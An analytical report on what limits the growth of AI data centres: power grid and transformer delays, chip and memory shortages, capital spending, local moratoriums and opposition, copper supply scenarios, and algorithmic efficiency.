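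Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that connecting a large new site to the grid could take up to seven years. New long-distance transmission lines can take longer. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, took 17 years to get from proposal to construction, partly because of objections to the route. A copper mine also takes an average of 17 years to get from discovery to production.

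Equipment is slow to arrive too. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery. The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. Both averages are shorter than the title's four years but longer than the roughly two years it takes to construct a data centre building. If a developer ordered the transformer on the first day of construction, the finished building would stand idle for more than five months.

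Companies therefore order early. Chevron bought seven large gas turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A smaller developer may not be able to take that risk.

Copper is only 10–15% of a transformer's price, and makers of electrical equipment seem to expect enough of it, since they are paying for new production lines. ABB's orders rose by 40% in the third quarter of 2026. Barclays worries that suppliers are adding so much capacity that they will have to cut prices, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays Warns Capacity Expansion Could Squeeze AI Data Center Suppliers’ Pricing* (2026).

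### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI processor needs very fast memory right beside it. Packaging companies mount the two together on a thin layer of silicon, then attach the assembly to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. If memory, packaging or substrates run short, finished processors go unused.

In August 2026, forecasts from Nvidia's customers implied that its revenue would double in the next financial year, but the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected growth of only about 70% because suppliers could not keep up. That would leave sales about 15% below what customers wanted. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) gives analysts' revenue estimate for the current year as $411 billion, which makes the gap about $123 billion. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, according to *What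 we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If customers' forecasts still imply a doubling, the gap narrows to 12.5%.

Both percentages are above the 10% threshold, but they apply to one year's sales, so the shortfall in total installed capacity would be smaller. Buyers also tend to order more than they need when they expect a shortage, and Nvidia gains if investors believe demand is unlimited. However, Nvidia had backed the forecast with $390 billion of supply commitments by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

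Memory is the biggest constraint that Nvidia names. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply it. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027.

Manufacturers can fix such shortages much faster than miners could. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand its dedicated substrate capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is due by the third quarter of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the financial year ending in January 2028.

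### What other companies say is short

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". The company had spent less that quarter than analysts predicted, partly because other companies delivered capacity late, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). A year earlier, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that Microsoft might end up with chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

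Amazon is in a similar position. Customers had booked its cloud capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, *Amazon earnings preview*, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were taking up the capacity almost as quickly (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). In August, the consultancy GlobalData concluded more broadly that demand is outrunning the supply of semiconductors, memory and power (Davison, *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race*, 2026).

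Ping Cheng, chairman of the Taiwanese power-equipment maker Delta Electronics, told investors that data-centre construction in the United States was being slowed by shortages of power and of technicians who can work on high-voltage direct current (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*). Delta sells fuel cells and direct-current systems, so it has an interest in publicising the power shortage. But the lack of technicians is awkward for the company, and it could also delay the 800-volt systems that would save copper.

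None of these companies cites a mineral shortage. The makers of optical parts come closest, because their lasers need indium phosphide. Indium is plentiful, but they are short of factories to make the wafers.

Microsoft's and Amazon's statements are only weak evidence that minerals are not the problem. The two companies buy finished servers and rent some of their buildings, so they would experience a copper shortage as a late transformer or building, and their executives might never mention copper. Delta's answer is more informative because Delta makes power equipment and has to buy copper itself.

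### Money

Finance could limit growth before power, equipment or chips do. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results showed $51.4 billion of quarterly capital spending and slower growth in its search business. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that rising infrastructure costs are forcing some of Microsoft's rivals to rely more on capital markets.

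If money ran short, a higher copper price would slightly reduce how much AI companies could build, even with plenty of copper on the market. If the price doubled from its record high, a company with a fixed budget would build about 1% less.

So far, though, budgets have not been fixed. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, reports that when components, including memory, became more expensive, Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 by 10%, from $200 billion to $220 billion, rather than build less. Jassy said that even this would not buy enough capacity to meet demand. Copper would have to cost more than ten times its record price to make AI capacity 10% more expensive. Amazon's decision is therefore the best direct evidence that AI companies would pay almost any likely price for metal, at least while investors let them.

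### Opposition to data centres

People who object to AI infrastructure can also oppose the data centre itself. Data Center Watch, run by an AI security company, counts the American projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed. Its figures for the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched those for all of 2025, and the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026). In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

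Stan's headline describes all 75 projects as blocked, but some were only delayed. Data Center Watch also sells its quarterly reports to people worried about this risk, so it benefits when the risk gets attention.

Many local governments have imposed moratoriums, which stop new projects for a fixed period while officials write rules on noise, water, electricity and land use. One of the earliest was in St Charles, Missouri, in August 2025. The other examples in the table are from *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

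| Place | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|
| St Charles, Missouri | August 2025 | One year |
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 2026 | One year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 2026 | 18 months |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 2026 | Six months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 2026 | Through 2031 |

Harpersville and Independence County adopted moratoriums before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's count of disrupted projects may miss the effect of these moratoriums, because it has no project to count when a developer decides not to apply.

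New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause in grid connections and an audit. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres have advanced in the 2026 elections, covering issues such as zoning, noise and whether voters must approve new projects.

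Developers sometimes get around a refusal. Superior's moratorium followed a Google proposal for a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota, where the moratorium does not apply. After Tucson's city council refused in August 2025 to annex the land for a large data centre, the developer pursued the project on the same site under county rules.

### Which opposition costs AI more

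Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about 4 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt, the low end of Nvidia's estimate, which includes chips, or 15 gigawatts at S&P Global's $13 billion. The 15-gigawatt figure is probably closer because developers often leave chips out of the values they announce. At the same pace, a full year's total would be 8 to 30 gigawatts, compared with the 30 gigawatts a year that the whole world adds in S&P Global's fastest forecast.

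Most of that capacity is probably not lost. Some projects were speculative, and others will open late. If chips are the scarcest input, the chips meant for a blocked site go to another one. Where a region is short of power, blocking one data centre leaves more electricity for its competitors. Opponents reduce total capacity only where developers are running out of sites with power, as Microsoft's experience suggests they sometimes are.

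Opponents of copper mines keep about 2% of the world's copper off the market. If every buyer lost the same percentage, data centre developers who had planned to add 30 gigawatts in a year would add 0.6 gigawatts less. This estimate is on the high side, because AI companies can outbid other buyers. Opposition to data centres would reduce growth by more than this if as little as 2 to 8% of the capacity it holds up were lost rather than delayed.

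That comparison understates the difference because it covers data centres in one country but mines around the world. Nobody has tracked how much of the blocked projects' capacity developers later built elsewhere, which weakens the comparison.

### When a refusal takes effect

A data centre can be running within two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and some take much less time. In 2024 xAI got the first part of its Memphis site running in about four months by using an existing factory. A county that refuses a data centre in 2026 therefore affects the supply of compute by 2028 or 2029, and opponents can stop construction within months.

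| Event in December 2026 | First effect on supply |
|---|---|
| A working copper mine closes | Within weeks |
| Opponents stop a data centre that is ready to build | 2027 to 2029 |
| Opponents stop a copper mine that is ready to build | About 2029 |
| Opponents block a newly discovered copper deposit | About 2043 |

Most disputed mines fall between the last two rows of the table. Resolution has its land but is unlikely to produce copper before the mid-2030s, and projects that still need their main permits would mostly start later. Refusing such a mine today affects copper supply in the late 2030s or the 2040s. Only closing a working mine can affect the data centres now under construction, and warehouse stocks would reduce the effect.

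An average copper mine takes 17 years to develop, long enough for a developer to plan and build six or seven data centres one after another. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 14% a year, it would be about nine times as high by then. Nobody can forecast AI that far ahead, so nobody can tell whether a deposit that opponents block today would have mattered to AI's growth.

### If AI grows faster than forecast

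In the IEA's faster-growth scenario, the Lift-Off Case, data centres use about 45% more electricity in 2035 than in its main forecast. The scenario assumes a more resilient supply chain and more flexibility about where data centres are built and how they get power. Limits in these areas now hold back AI's growth before a copper shortage would, so easing them would bring copper closer to being the main constraint.

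Growth could exceed even that scenario. In the IEA's main forecast, AI servers' electricity use rises 30% a year, while Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year. Revenue can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips cost more per watt, but the difference is large.

The next table estimates the copper price at three rates of construction. It assumes 35 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a fixed world supply of 28 million tonnes a year, and a demand elasticity of −0.2 for other buyers. The price at 30 gigawatts a year is set to the September 2026 record.

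| Built per year | Copper needed, tonnes | Share of world supply | Copper price | Added cost of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | 1.05 million | 4% | Record of $14,779 | – |
| 100 GW | 3.5 million | 12.5% | 1.6 times the record | 0.6% |
| 300 GW | 10.5 million | 37.5% | 8.7 times the record | 8% |

At 100 gigawatts a year, AI companies would barely notice the price. At 300 gigawatts a year, the added cost would be about 8%, close to the 10% threshold, and local opposition would start to matter. If the 550,000 tonnes a year that opponents now hold back reached the market, the added cost would fall to under 7%.

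In the extreme case in the last row, other buyers would have to give up about a third of their copper, and governments would probably start rationing it long before the price rose almost ninefold. The table also leaves out how mines, recyclers and cable designers would respond. This case seems unlikely before the 2030s because chipmakers and electricity companies would first have to expand enormously.

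### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, although they don't directly add to AI compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a 10% loss of compute in about five weeks. A copper shortage that significantly cut compute might therefore have a much smaller effect on what AI can do.

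Better algorithms would only partly offset a hardware shortage, because researchers need compute to find and test them, and a shortage would slow that work. Efficiency gains have also not led companies to build less so far, because people use more AI when it becomes cheaper to run.

In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, better software, hardware and buildings cut data centres' electricity use in 2035 by more than 15%, with demand for AI and other digital services unchanged. The copper that data centres need should fall by a similar percentage. Even so, they would use about 970 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035, twice as much as in 2025.
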